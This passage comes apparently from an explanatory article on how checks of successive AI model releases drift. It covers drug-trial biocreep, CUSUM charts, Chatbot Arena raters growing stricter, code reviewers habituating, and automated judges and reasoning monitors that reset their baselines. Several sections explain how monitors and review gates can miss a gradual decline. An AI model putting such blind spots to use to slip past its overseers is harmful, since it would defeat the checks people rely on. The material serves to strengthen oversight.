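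Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tested what happens when the protections fail, by letting the proportion of patients who could benefit from this class of drugs fall from 95 to 45 per cent over the 11 trials. The old estimates of how well the drugs worked were then too high, and an ineffective drug was approved in up to 16.3 per cent of chains. Larger trials helped less than before, and the figure was still as high as 10.2 per cent after 500 outcomes. When the analysis also ignored the uncertainty in the comparator's effect, an ineffective drug was approved in 30.7 per cent of chains in the worst of these settings.

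A series of AI models is most like the setting in which each new drug resembles the current standard. With the patient population still changing, the researchers drew new drugs from a narrow range centred slightly below the current standard. Ineffective approvals occurred in 23.3 per cent of chains, even with the right analysis. There were none when the range stayed centred at the same modest level throughout. When the drugs varied widely, however, letting the range move with the standard reduced biocreep. This fits the arithmetic, since a moving reference does the most harm when changes are small and mostly in one direction.

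The first measurement mattered too. In one setting, the chains that later approved an ineffective drug had started with a higher estimate of the first drug's effect than the others. There were only 19 such chains, but the explanation is simple enough. Every later estimate included the first one, so a lucky first trial made all the drugs after it look better. (How error builds up when anchors are linked in this way is a separate problem.)

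*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concluded that the margins researchers choose do not, on average, prevent treatment effects from getting worse. Poorly run trials also make it easier for a worse drug to pass. If 10 per cent of patients switch to the other treatment, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020). A safety test made up mostly of prompts that every version refuses would similarly make it easier for a worse version to pass.

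One suggested remedy is to restore the original baseline. In migraine prevention, where several similar drugs now compete, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the non-inferiority margin at least partly on the comparator's own placebo trials. Chains of comparisons can also form among medical devices, and *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* (2021) raises this concern about heart stents and valves tested only against the previous generation.

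### Updates to medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem for diagnostic software. Diagnostic software resembles AI releases more than drugs do, because a company can update software far more often than it can replace a drug. The simulation measured sensitivity, the share of true cases the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved.

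In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed updates that each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures switching roles each time. Each update looked like a fair trade, but two in a row left both measures worse. When proposals had to be compared with the last approved version, almost nine updates passed on average, and sensitivity fell from 78.8 to 71.5 per cent. When they had to be compared with the original version, about one passed, and sensitivity ended at 77.9 per cent.

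A fixed anchor did badly in another simulation, where the software first improved and then went through cycles of decline and recovery. The original version had a sensitivity of only 69.7 per cent, so later versions could lose most of what they had gained and still pass. The rule based on the original version approved over 40 updates and ended at 74.9 per cent, compared with 80.1 per cent for the rule based on the last approved version. A fixed anchor detects decline only below its own level, so the test becomes too easy to pass as the product improves.

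Feng and colleagues' solution was to compare each proposal with every version approved so far. It did well in both simulations, with final sensitivities of 77.8 and 79.9 per cent, but it responded more slowly to good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent under the last-version rule. That seems a reasonable trade-off where a gradual loss would be dangerous.

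These results assume a stable population of patients. In a later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) points out that some methods designed for changing conditions guarantee only that the deployed software will do nearly as well as the best sequence of proposed updates. If all the updates are poor, the software can meet that guarantee and still perform poorly. Feng's alternative lets the software decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. Provided conditions change gradually, the average error stays below that penalty plus a small margin, so the penalty serves as an absolute standard.

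### The cumulative sum chart

Checking each version against a fixed anchor still wastes information if the developer looks at only one result at a time. Three slightly low scores in a row are stronger evidence of decline than one. The statistician E. S. Page published a method for combining them in 1954, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. To detect a fall, the developer calculates

new total = max(0, old total + (T − x) − k)

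T is a fixed target and x is the latest score, so T − x is the shortfall. The allowance, k, is a small amount subtracted each time (not the number of versions, as in the earlier formula). The total starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it passes a decision limit, h.

A plain sum of shortfalls would wander further from zero by chance, even if the model never changed. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the allowance pulls the total back down, so that only a persistent shortfall can build up. The allowance is usually half the size of the shift the user wants to detect. The total also never goes below zero, so a run of good scores can't offset a later decline. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection.

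Suppose the developer has established with a large test that the first version refuses 98.0 per cent of harmful requests, and runs only 1,000 prompts on each later version. To detect a fall of 1 point, the developer sets the allowance at 0.5, and chooses a limit of 1.5. Without random error, the totals would be:

| Update | Refusal rate (%) | Shortfall from 98.0 | Total with fixed target | Drop from previous version | Total with moving target |
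|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 97.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 96.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 96.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 96.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

With the fixed target, the total passes the limit at the fourth update. Random error may make the alarm earlier or later, but it would usually come by the fifth. An unchanged model would cause a false alarm less than once in 1,000 releases. The chart can also be used to estimate when the decline began, usually as the first update after the total was last at zero. Here that is the second update, one version after the decline actually began.

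If the developer resets the target to the previous version's score each time, every drop is smaller than the allowance, so the total stays at zero. A smaller allowance would catch this decline but miss a slower one. With no allowance and one score per version, the scores in between would cancel out and the drops would add up to the difference between the first and latest scores, which is the same as comparing the latest version with the first.

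*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares CUSUM with the older Shewhart chart, which checks each result separately against fixed limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the target. When the true average shifts by one standard deviation, the Shewhart chart takes 44 results on average to detect the change, while CUSUM takes 10. CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms in this comparison, one every 465 results instead of one every 370.

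Those figures assume that the random errors in successive results are independent. In an example from Bourazas, a moderate correlation between neighbouring results raises the false alarm rate from one in 200 to one in 38. AI developers could face this problem if they reuse the same small set of prompts and compare the scores with a target measured on different prompts, because any quirk of the reused prompts would affect every score.

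### Sudden faults

Combining results is no longer an advantage when the shift is large. The Shewhart chart detects a shift of three standard deviations after 2.0 results on average, while CUSUM takes 2.6. Engineers often run the two charts together for this reason.

A comparison with the previous version serves much the same purpose. Suppose a training error lowers one release's refusal rate for harmful requests by 3 percentage points. Even with 1,000 prompts per model, the check in the example would have about a 99 per cent chance of triggering an alarm. The developer would also have few possible causes to investigate, because relatively little has changed since the last release. A comparison with a model from two years ago could reveal the same fall, but any change made since then might be the cause.

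Comparing each version with the previous one can also catch a fault that comparing it with the original misses. If the refusal rate rose from 98.0 to 99.5 per cent over several versions and then fell to 97.5 in one release, the new version would be 2 points worse than the previous one. It would be only 0.5 points worse than the original, which is within the 1-point margin.

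## How human reviewers' standards move

The calculations so far have assumed a judge whose standard never changes. People's standards do change, and one long-standing explanation is adaptation-level theory, which the American psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book of that name. He proposed that people judge a thing against a pooled memory of similar things they have met. The average of that memory is the adaptation level. In its simplest form, the theory is

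J = c(x − A)

where x is the quality of the thing in front of the person, A is the adaptation level and c is a positive constant. The judgment, J, is favourable when x is above A and unfavourable when it is below.

Suppose a reader has seen three AI answers worth 50, 60 and 70 points. Her adaptation level, here the average of those scores, is 60, so an answer worth 65 seems good. If she first reads two more answers, worth 80 and 90, the level rises to 70 and the 65-point answer seems poor. If those two are worth 20 and 30 instead, the level falls to 46 and the 65-point answer seems excellent.

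Adaptation-level theory implies that standards should rise as systems improve and fall as they decline. It also implies that nobody stays satisfied for long, because deviations from an average add up to zero, and so favourable and unfavourable judgments balance out however good things get. The baseline that Moore and colleagues estimated from Twitter posts is an adaptation level that covers only recent years, as a weighted average of their temperatures.

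### Old recordings, new marks

Engineers who build synthetic voices can test directly whether listeners' standards have moved, by replaying old recordings unchanged. In the usual test, listeners rate each recording from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the engineers report the average. In *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022), listeners rated representative systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013.

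Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, put 187 systems from 12 years of speech research into a single listening test. The new listeners largely agreed with the original ones about which systems were better, with correlations above 0.9 within each competition. But the scores changed, typically by 0.1 to 0.8 points depending on the competition.

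The same researchers then removed the weaker systems in stages until only the top 11 were left, five of which were human speech. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) report in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* that nobody had rated any of these 11 a 1 in the full test, but many listeners now did. The score of the system that came last fell by 1.28 points. The full test used Japanese listeners and the later ones used native English speakers, which might explain some of the difference. However, several of the best systems scored slightly higher than before, whereas a harsher audience would have marked everything down.

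The same voice therefore scores higher when the other voices in the test are worse. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, which summarises later experiments by Le Maguer, King and Harte, also reports that scores depend on both the better and the worse systems in a test. But these effects occur within a single session, so they don't show whether the standard listeners bring to a test changes over months.

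### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes it has, since developers can change the model without changing the product's name. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether the users had changed instead.

The researchers used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt and read answers from two anonymous models. Visitors vote that one answer is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad, and only afterwards learn which models wrote them. The researchers kept the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which neither model could change over time, because each was either a dated version that its developer had published as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or a model with published weights. They left out names such as gemini-pro that could refer to a different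 model from one month to the next.

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple rule. The voter sees the two answers as having qualities q₁ and q₂, and has a threshold, r, that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

Even if the models stay the same, the share of these votes can rise because voters raise their threshold, or because they read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers q. Both are changes in the voters, but the answers themselves might also get worse, for example if people ask harder questions or the company running a model changes its settings.

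The researchers gave each pair of models its own starting level and estimated how the share of "both are bad" votes changed over time within pairs. The share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or about 21 points a year. It averaged 17.1 per cent across the whole period.

The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5 per cent to 23.3 per cent overall.

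Voters' choices between the two answers hardly changed. From January to August 2024, when people cast 92 per cent of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, so the evidence for a stable ranking comes mainly from 2024.

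The models on the site improved a great deal over the period. A typical model from August 2024 has an expected score of about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4 per cent of all votes, including those on new models, at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end. This is close to what Helson's theory predicts, with better answers and a higher standard roughly cancelling out.

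Users' standards rose as the models improved. The theory predicts that standards would fall if the models declined, but the Arena study couldn't test this because the models kept getting better. A rising standard has the opposite effect to the one in the cod bay, making an unchanged model look worse. A developer who relied on users' absolute ratings would therefore see a decline that hadn't happened.

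### Prompts, settings and the website

Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate on many subsets of the votes to see whether something other than the voters could explain the rise.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Prompts that recur often | 1.61 | 0.96 |
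| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Dated models with stable answer length | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Within periods between changes to the web page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Pairs judged over at least six months | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

Harder prompts are the most obvious alternative explanation. The researchers couldn't read the prompts, but they had labels for language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty. An AI model had assigned the difficulty labels afterwards using the same written criteria throughout, so their meaning didn't shift with the voters. Controlling for all these labels lowered the trend only to 1.63 points.

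People may still have made their prompts harder in ways the labels missed. If these unmeasured features changed as much as the measured ones, prompts would have to explain 23 per cent of the variation in votes within pairs to account for the whole trend, and the measured features explain only 2 per cent. Changes in prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, but the most direct check, which uses prompts that recur often, is too imprecise to settle the question.

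Changes to the models' settings are a greater worry. A model with fixed weights can still behave differently if its operator changes the hidden instructions or the limit on answer length. The researchers checked 40 models for changes in answer length, and only eight passed their test for stability. Some of the others probably failed because the estimates were noisy, but answers from Llama 3 70B, whose weights never changed, grew by 5.9 per cent a month. Either its settings or the questions people asked it must have changed. Among dated models with stable answer length, the trend was still clear but smaller, at 0.97 points.

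Changes to the website could also have affected how people voted. The public code shows 56 changes to the voting page. When the researchers looked only at trends between those changes, "both are bad" still rose by 1.03 points a month. The jumps at the 11 largest changes were also no bigger on average than jumps at comparison dates.

Several of the strictest checks therefore give about 1 point a month. They cover different models and periods, so their agreement may be partly accidental, but the judges' drift could well be smaller than the headline figure. Even 1 point a month would add up to 12 points in a year.

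### The same voters, and new ones

Ratings of a product often fall because enthusiasts try it first and more critical people come later. That can't be the whole explanation on Arena. Among 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month. The trend was also positive when they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair more than a month apart, though only 11,642 votes were available for that test. (The log identifies voters by internet address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office.)

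Newcomers also became harsher. People who arrived in August 2024 were 11.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers on their first recorded Arena vote than people who first voted on the same pair in May 2023. If the later arrivals had higher standards, they had probably formed them outside Arena, perhaps by using better chatbots. But they may also have been different kinds of people from the earlier arrivals.

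Seeing a strong pair of models in one vote did not make a voter's next verdict harsher. The researchers could test this because the site chose which models each voter saw. When they compared each voter only with themselves, the verdict after a strong pair was slightly milder. Chen and colleagues say this fits a standard that pools experience over a long time, so that one more answer changes it little. It would also fit a standard that rose for reasons unrelated to the models people had seen.

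The study can't separate these explanations. The models' average quality rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes about as well. The votes also don't show whether someone had a higher threshold or read more carefully. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people see stronger or weaker AI systems and then all rate the same saved answers.

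Arena's voters chose to compare chatbots, so the general public may adapt more slowly than they did. Half of the votes came from pairs of chatbots that people had judged over about two months or less, so the long trend depends on joining many short, overlapping records. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or levelled off since then.

### Removing the shared drift

If voters become harsher towards every model, the change on some models can be used to correct the verdicts on another. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 frozen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" from pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that change from the verdicts on its own pairs:

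corrected share = observed share − change on other models' pairs

Suppose voters reject both answers in 15 per cent of the pairs that include a particular model, and in 22 per cent five months later. If the share rose by 6 points over the same period in pairs without that model, only 1 point of the 7-point rise is left to explain.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average was 0.19, with a significant rise in three models and a significant fall in one. Each model's correction was estimated without its own votes, so this is a fair test of whether the method works on a new model. The method is an example of re-anchoring, which uses unchanged items to correct for a change in the judge.

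The subtraction removes anything that affects all the models alike, which would include the effect of everyone asking harder questions. Its success is therefore good evidence that the drift was shared, but not that it came from the voters. Chen and colleagues also warn against discarding the uncorrected figures. If people now need more from an AI system, a measure of current satisfaction ought to reflect that.

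Another way to find out whose standard has moved is to compare human reviewers with a rater that stays fixed. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) did this for ICLR, a large AI conference, using an automated rater with the same prompt throughout. The link between elaborate wording and a paper's score fell from +0.142 to −0.015 in the human reviews but barely changed for the automated rater, from +0.080 to +0.082. The human reviewers had stopped rewarding a style that had become easy to produce, which seems sensible, while the automated rater kept applying an outdated standard.

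### When bad examples become rare or common

In a laboratory experiment, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who saw a steady mix did not change their judgments.

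Telling people that blue dots would definitely become rarer made little difference to the effect, which also remained when the researchers asked people to be consistent and paid them for it. The effect also appeared with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When people acted as an ethics board and unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

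In another version of the experiment, blue dots became more common and the effect reversed, so people became less likely to call a given dot blue. If reviewers of AI systems behave the same way, they will object to milder faults as serious ones disappear, which is consistent with what happened on Arena. They would also let borderline faults pass as serious ones multiply, which would make a gradual decline harder to notice. However, Levari and colleagues tested the reversal only with coloured dots, and over a single session.

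In visual search studies, by contrast, people looking for a target in a cluttered scene, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe this as a more cautious standard, which makes people less likely to call an ambiguous item a target. A reviewer searching thousands of transcripts for one dangerous answer may be doing something closer to visual search than to sorting dots, so reviewers may not always become stricter when failures become rare.

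### Signs of growing leniency

People can become more generous in their ratings even when what they are rating hasn't improved. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. For AI systems, the most direct evidence comes from programmers who review code written by AI agents.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people over about seven months. Each had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's record, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Across ten stages of experience, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

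Reviewers may approve more of the agents' code because they accept lower quality, because they look less carefully and miss faults, or because the code has improved. Yu and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also attract fewer comments. The code may have improved, since all four of the main agents received updates during the study period, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

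Approval of AI-written code rose while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. They may have come to trust the agents more, or the agents may have improved. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence against a general improvement in the code. But each reviewer's experience increases as time passes, and with a median of only 17 reviews per person, it is hard to separate the two effects.

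The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because queues grew longer, not because reviewers read more slowly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also notes that studies of the same collection of code changes reach different conclusions about whether acceptance and review effort are rising or falling, depending on which agents and projects they include. The results are a reasonable warning about habituation, but they don't establish that reviewers accepted worse code.

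One participant interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking an AI system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others said they checked less when they were busy or the task mattered little, and some noticed the lapse only when an answer surprised them. A system that declines slowly may never give an answer surprising enough to alert them.

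People may also supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports figures from Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some may have stopped checking every action and instead watched for the ones that mattered.

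Research still lacks a study that follows reviewers for months while the systems they review get worse. *CRiDiT* (2026) provides short-term evidence from an experiment that tracked people's trust in an AI system as they used it. In 16 of 25 moments when the system's output worsened, their trust did not change. They may not have noticed, or may have thought the lapse too small to matter. Either would help a decline go unchallenged, but neither shows that they had lowered their standard.

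### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers may also start work without a settled standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues described this early in the use of AI models as evaluators, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine software practitioners use a tool that helped them write tests for a model's output. For most of the practitioners, the model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

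The practitioners needed criteria to grade the model's outputs, but they needed to see outputs before they knew what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift". Some practitioners wanted to add a rule when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted a rule to suit what the model was producing. Two began by failing any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

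This may have been a sensible correction to a rule that was too strict, but it also lowered the standard, and they arrived at the new one by looking at the model's failures. Someone who reads only the final rule would not know that it was once stricter. Several practitioners realised that they needed to go back and change earlier grades, which at least applies one standard to the whole batch. Another instead twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

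Single sessions with nine people can't show what happens over a series of releases, and the ratings that developers already collect are often little help. Measuring drift in a rater requires asking the same person to rate the same output again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the most widely used sets of human ratings for training AI models rarely include these repeats. When they do, the ratings can be erratic. One person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. A researcher would need many repeats to tell a change in standard from ordinary inconsistency.

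### What a side-by-side choice leaves out

Choosing the better of two answers avoids much of this problem, because the reviewer doesn't need to remember a standard. This is the most likely reason Arena's rankings held steady in 2024 while its absolute verdicts drifted. A developer might reasonably conclude that reviewers should always compare a new model with another one.

But a slow decline can still go unnoticed if that other model is always the previous version, as in the refusal-rate example. Suppose reviewers who see two successive versions side by side prefer the older one by 51% to 49%. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result would look like a tie. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Chen and colleagues use to rank the models on Arena, the odds from successive comparisons multiply, so after ten such updates reviewers would prefer the original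 to the latest version by about 60% to 40%.

Even a direct comparison between those two models wouldn't show whether the latest version was good enough, because reviewers could split 60 to 40 whether both were excellent or both were unacceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest asking reviewers each time which model is better and whether each is acceptable, although the answer about acceptability is the one that can drift.

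## How automated evaluators lose their reference point

If the test prompts, judge and settings stay the same, an automated evaluator applies the same standard to the tenth version of a model as to the first, apart from random variation. But developers often change these things, usually for good reasons, and the new results may then not be comparable with the old ones. Some developers also choose a measure that can't show a long decline.

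### Counting changed outcomes

After an update, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same requests and count how often they behave differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose this check for AI systems in everyday use. Their statistic is

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where x is a request and gₜ(x) is what version t does with it, such as answering, declining, passing it to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests that the two versions handle differently. In practice, the developer estimates it on a stored set of test requests.

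D is meant to reveal silent changes of policy, and it should work well for a single update. Abbas and colleagues point out that a change may be an improvement, so D only identifies requests that someone should inspect. It also misses changes in what an answer says. If a model switched from good medical advice to bad, D would be zero, so they recommend scoring correctness as well.

D says much less about a series of updates. Suppose a developer tests every version on 1,000 requests, and each of ten updates changes the outcome for 20 of them. D is 2 per cent every time, but the updates could have had very different effects:

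| What each update does | D at each update | Requests handled differently by the first and last versions | Total change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusing another 20 requests | 2% | 20% | 200 fewer |
| Stops refusing 10 requests and starts refusing 10 others, different ones each time | 2% | 20% | None |
| Switches the same 20 requests back and forth | 2% | 0% | None |

The sum of the ten values of D is only an upper limit, here 20 per cent, on the difference between the first and last versions. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to save the outcome of every request, compare the latest version with the first, and count the changes in each direction separately.

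Random variation also adds to D. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs of the same version will disagree about it half the time. With 40 such requests in the test set, D would be about 2 per cent even if nobody had updated the model. These disagreements don't build up across versions, so D would still be about 2 per cent between the first version and the eleventh. The sign of drift is a D that grows as the versions get further apart and exceeds the D between two runs of the same version.

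### Rebuilding the baseline after an update

Some monitoring systems store a description of a system's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when the system departs from it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed one for AI agents in financial institutions. It monitors the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts. Software converts each piece of reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average embedding over a set of approved runs is the baseline, which they call the Golden Path. The monitor then calculates

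distance = 1 − cos(b, p)

where b is the baseline and p is the average of recent runs. The distance is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. If it moderately exceeds a threshold, a person reviews a sample of the reasoning. If the excess is large or lasts too long, the agent goes out of service.

The bank usually doesn't control the model underneath the agent. When the provider replaces that model, the new one may word its reasoning differently even if it reaches the same decisions. Comparing the new model's reasoning with the old baseline could cause false alarms, or give the bank false confidence that the monitor still works. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require the bank to suspend the agent, discard the baseline and clear the record of recent runs that the monitor uses. The agent must then pass a set of tests, the validation gate, which also produces a new baseline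 and alarm threshold. They allow no exceptions for agents in the two highest of their three risk tiers.

The gate stops a bank from putting an untested agent back into service and treating whatever it does as normal. For the riskiest agents, testers try to hijack the agent with malicious instructions and check how it behaves at the limits of what its tools allow. They also collect at least 500 samples of its reasoning, which must cover its documented tasks, including unusual cases, without varying too much. Staff must mark at least 10 per cent of the samples as acceptable by hand.

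None of these requirements involves comparing the new agent with the old one. Suppose an agent assesses loan applications, and the gate requires it to decide at least 90 per cent of test cases correctly. The original scores 98 per cent, and after three successive provider updates the scores are 96, 94 and 92 per cent. The agent passes every time, and each reset brings the distance back to about zero. The monitor reports no drift, although wrong decisions have risen from two in every hundred to eight.

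The gate limits this decline, because an agent that scored below 90 per cent would fail. A monitor that reset its baseline without a pass mark would be much worse. But the gate limits decline only in what it tests, and the tests may change too. The gate also depends partly on staff deciding which reasoning is acceptable, and their standards can shift.

Much of the history would survive a reset, because Narayanan and Nagaraj require a tamper-evident log of every run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and output, and banks typically keep such records for seven years. But nobody has to compare the new version with the old one. Before discarding the old baseline, the bank could run the same test cases through both versions and compare their decisions, so that differences in wording wouldn't matter. If these comparisons showed a small loss at each reset, the bank could see the overall decline.

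Resets also limit what public monitoring can show. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* tracks 25 models by adding up how far each model's scores fall below its own running average. This is similar to a CUSUM chart, but without a fixed target. The calculation restarts whenever the test configuration changes and then needs ten days of results before it can raise an alarm. No alarm was active on 8 November 2026, which is decent evidence against a recent, sustained drop but not against losses before the last restart. The site also emails users when a model's coding score falls five points in a week, but these alerts would miss a slower decline.

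### Replacing the judge

Many developers use an AI model as the judge and replace it when a better one comes out. Suppose the old judge, J₁, gave the previous model, M₁, a score of 90, and the new judge, J₂, gives the new model, M₂, a score of 90 as well. The score looks stable. But if the new judge scored the previous model's saved answers, it might give them 93. The change in the reported score then has two parts:

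J₂(M₂) − J₁(M₁) = [J₂(M₂) − J₂(M₁)] + [J₂(M₁) − J₁(M₁)]

0 = −3 + 3

The model has got three points worse and the judge three points more lenient, so the score has not changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". To resolve it, the developer needs the missing score, J₂(M₁), which is the new judge's score for the old model. Getting that score requires the old model's answers or a working copy of the model.

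Several researchers have measured the judge's part by giving successive versions the same material. For Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, AI judges marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge marked every essay three times. The essays stayed the same, but all five changes of version moved the average score by more than chance could explain:

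| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would see its pupils apparently lose 133 points without writing any worse. A school that switched between the two Nova models would see a large improvement, which could hide a real decline. The two Sonnet updates also moved in opposite directions, so a developer can't assume that newer judges are stricter. (All the judges ran on one hosting service, and some of the change may have come from its software and not from the models.)

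Rescoring a few old essays was enough to detect most of the changes. With 20 essays marked by both versions, a standard statistical test had at least an 86 per cent chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus models took about 100 essays.

Many people check a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores, but correlation doesn't measure leniency. If a judge adds 100 points to every essay's score, its correlation with the human scores stays the same. The correlations for Sunkavalli's 12 judges were all between 0.47 and 0.56, while their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Another common measure of agreement, which depends partly on the level of the scores, shifted clearly in four of the five version changes. A developer tracking it could have seen that something had changed, but not whether the judge had become stricter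 or more lenient.

### When the average is misleading

A uniform change in leniency is fairly easy to deal with, but Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that the change is often uneven. They gave a fixed set of machine learning research proposals to old and new versions of three judges. All three were models with published weights, so no provider could alter them during the experiment.

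Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, on weak and strong proposals alike. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. No single correction to the scores could fix this, because the two Gemma versions ranked the proposals differently.

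Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed when turning that assessment into a number, partly because of how the prompt was worded. In a separate test of code reviews, the same model could tell good code from bad. A developer who used this judge to score successive models would probably see almost perfect stability, because it would give nearly everything the same score.

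Zhang and Yang suggest checking for each problem with about 200 calls to the judge before relying on a new version. If more than half of the items receive the same score, the developer should not use the new version. If the ranking of the items changes more between versions than between two runs of the same version, the developer should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the average score has changed, a correction may be enough. They chose the exact limits after seeing most of their data. The rule gave sensible results for two later pairs of judges, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, which is encouraging but a weak test.

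If someone had selected the top 30 per cent of proposals, replacing Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2 would have changed 59 per cent of the selection. Most of that turnover also occurred, on average, when a single version scored the proposals twice, so the new version added only 14 percentage points. For Gemma, the selection changed by 39 per cent, and the new version accounted for 35 points of that.

### Better judges with new mistakes

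Developers replace automated judges partly because they expect newer models to judge better. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested this by giving the same prompts to successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The models judged search results that people had already graded from 0 to 3 for relevance.

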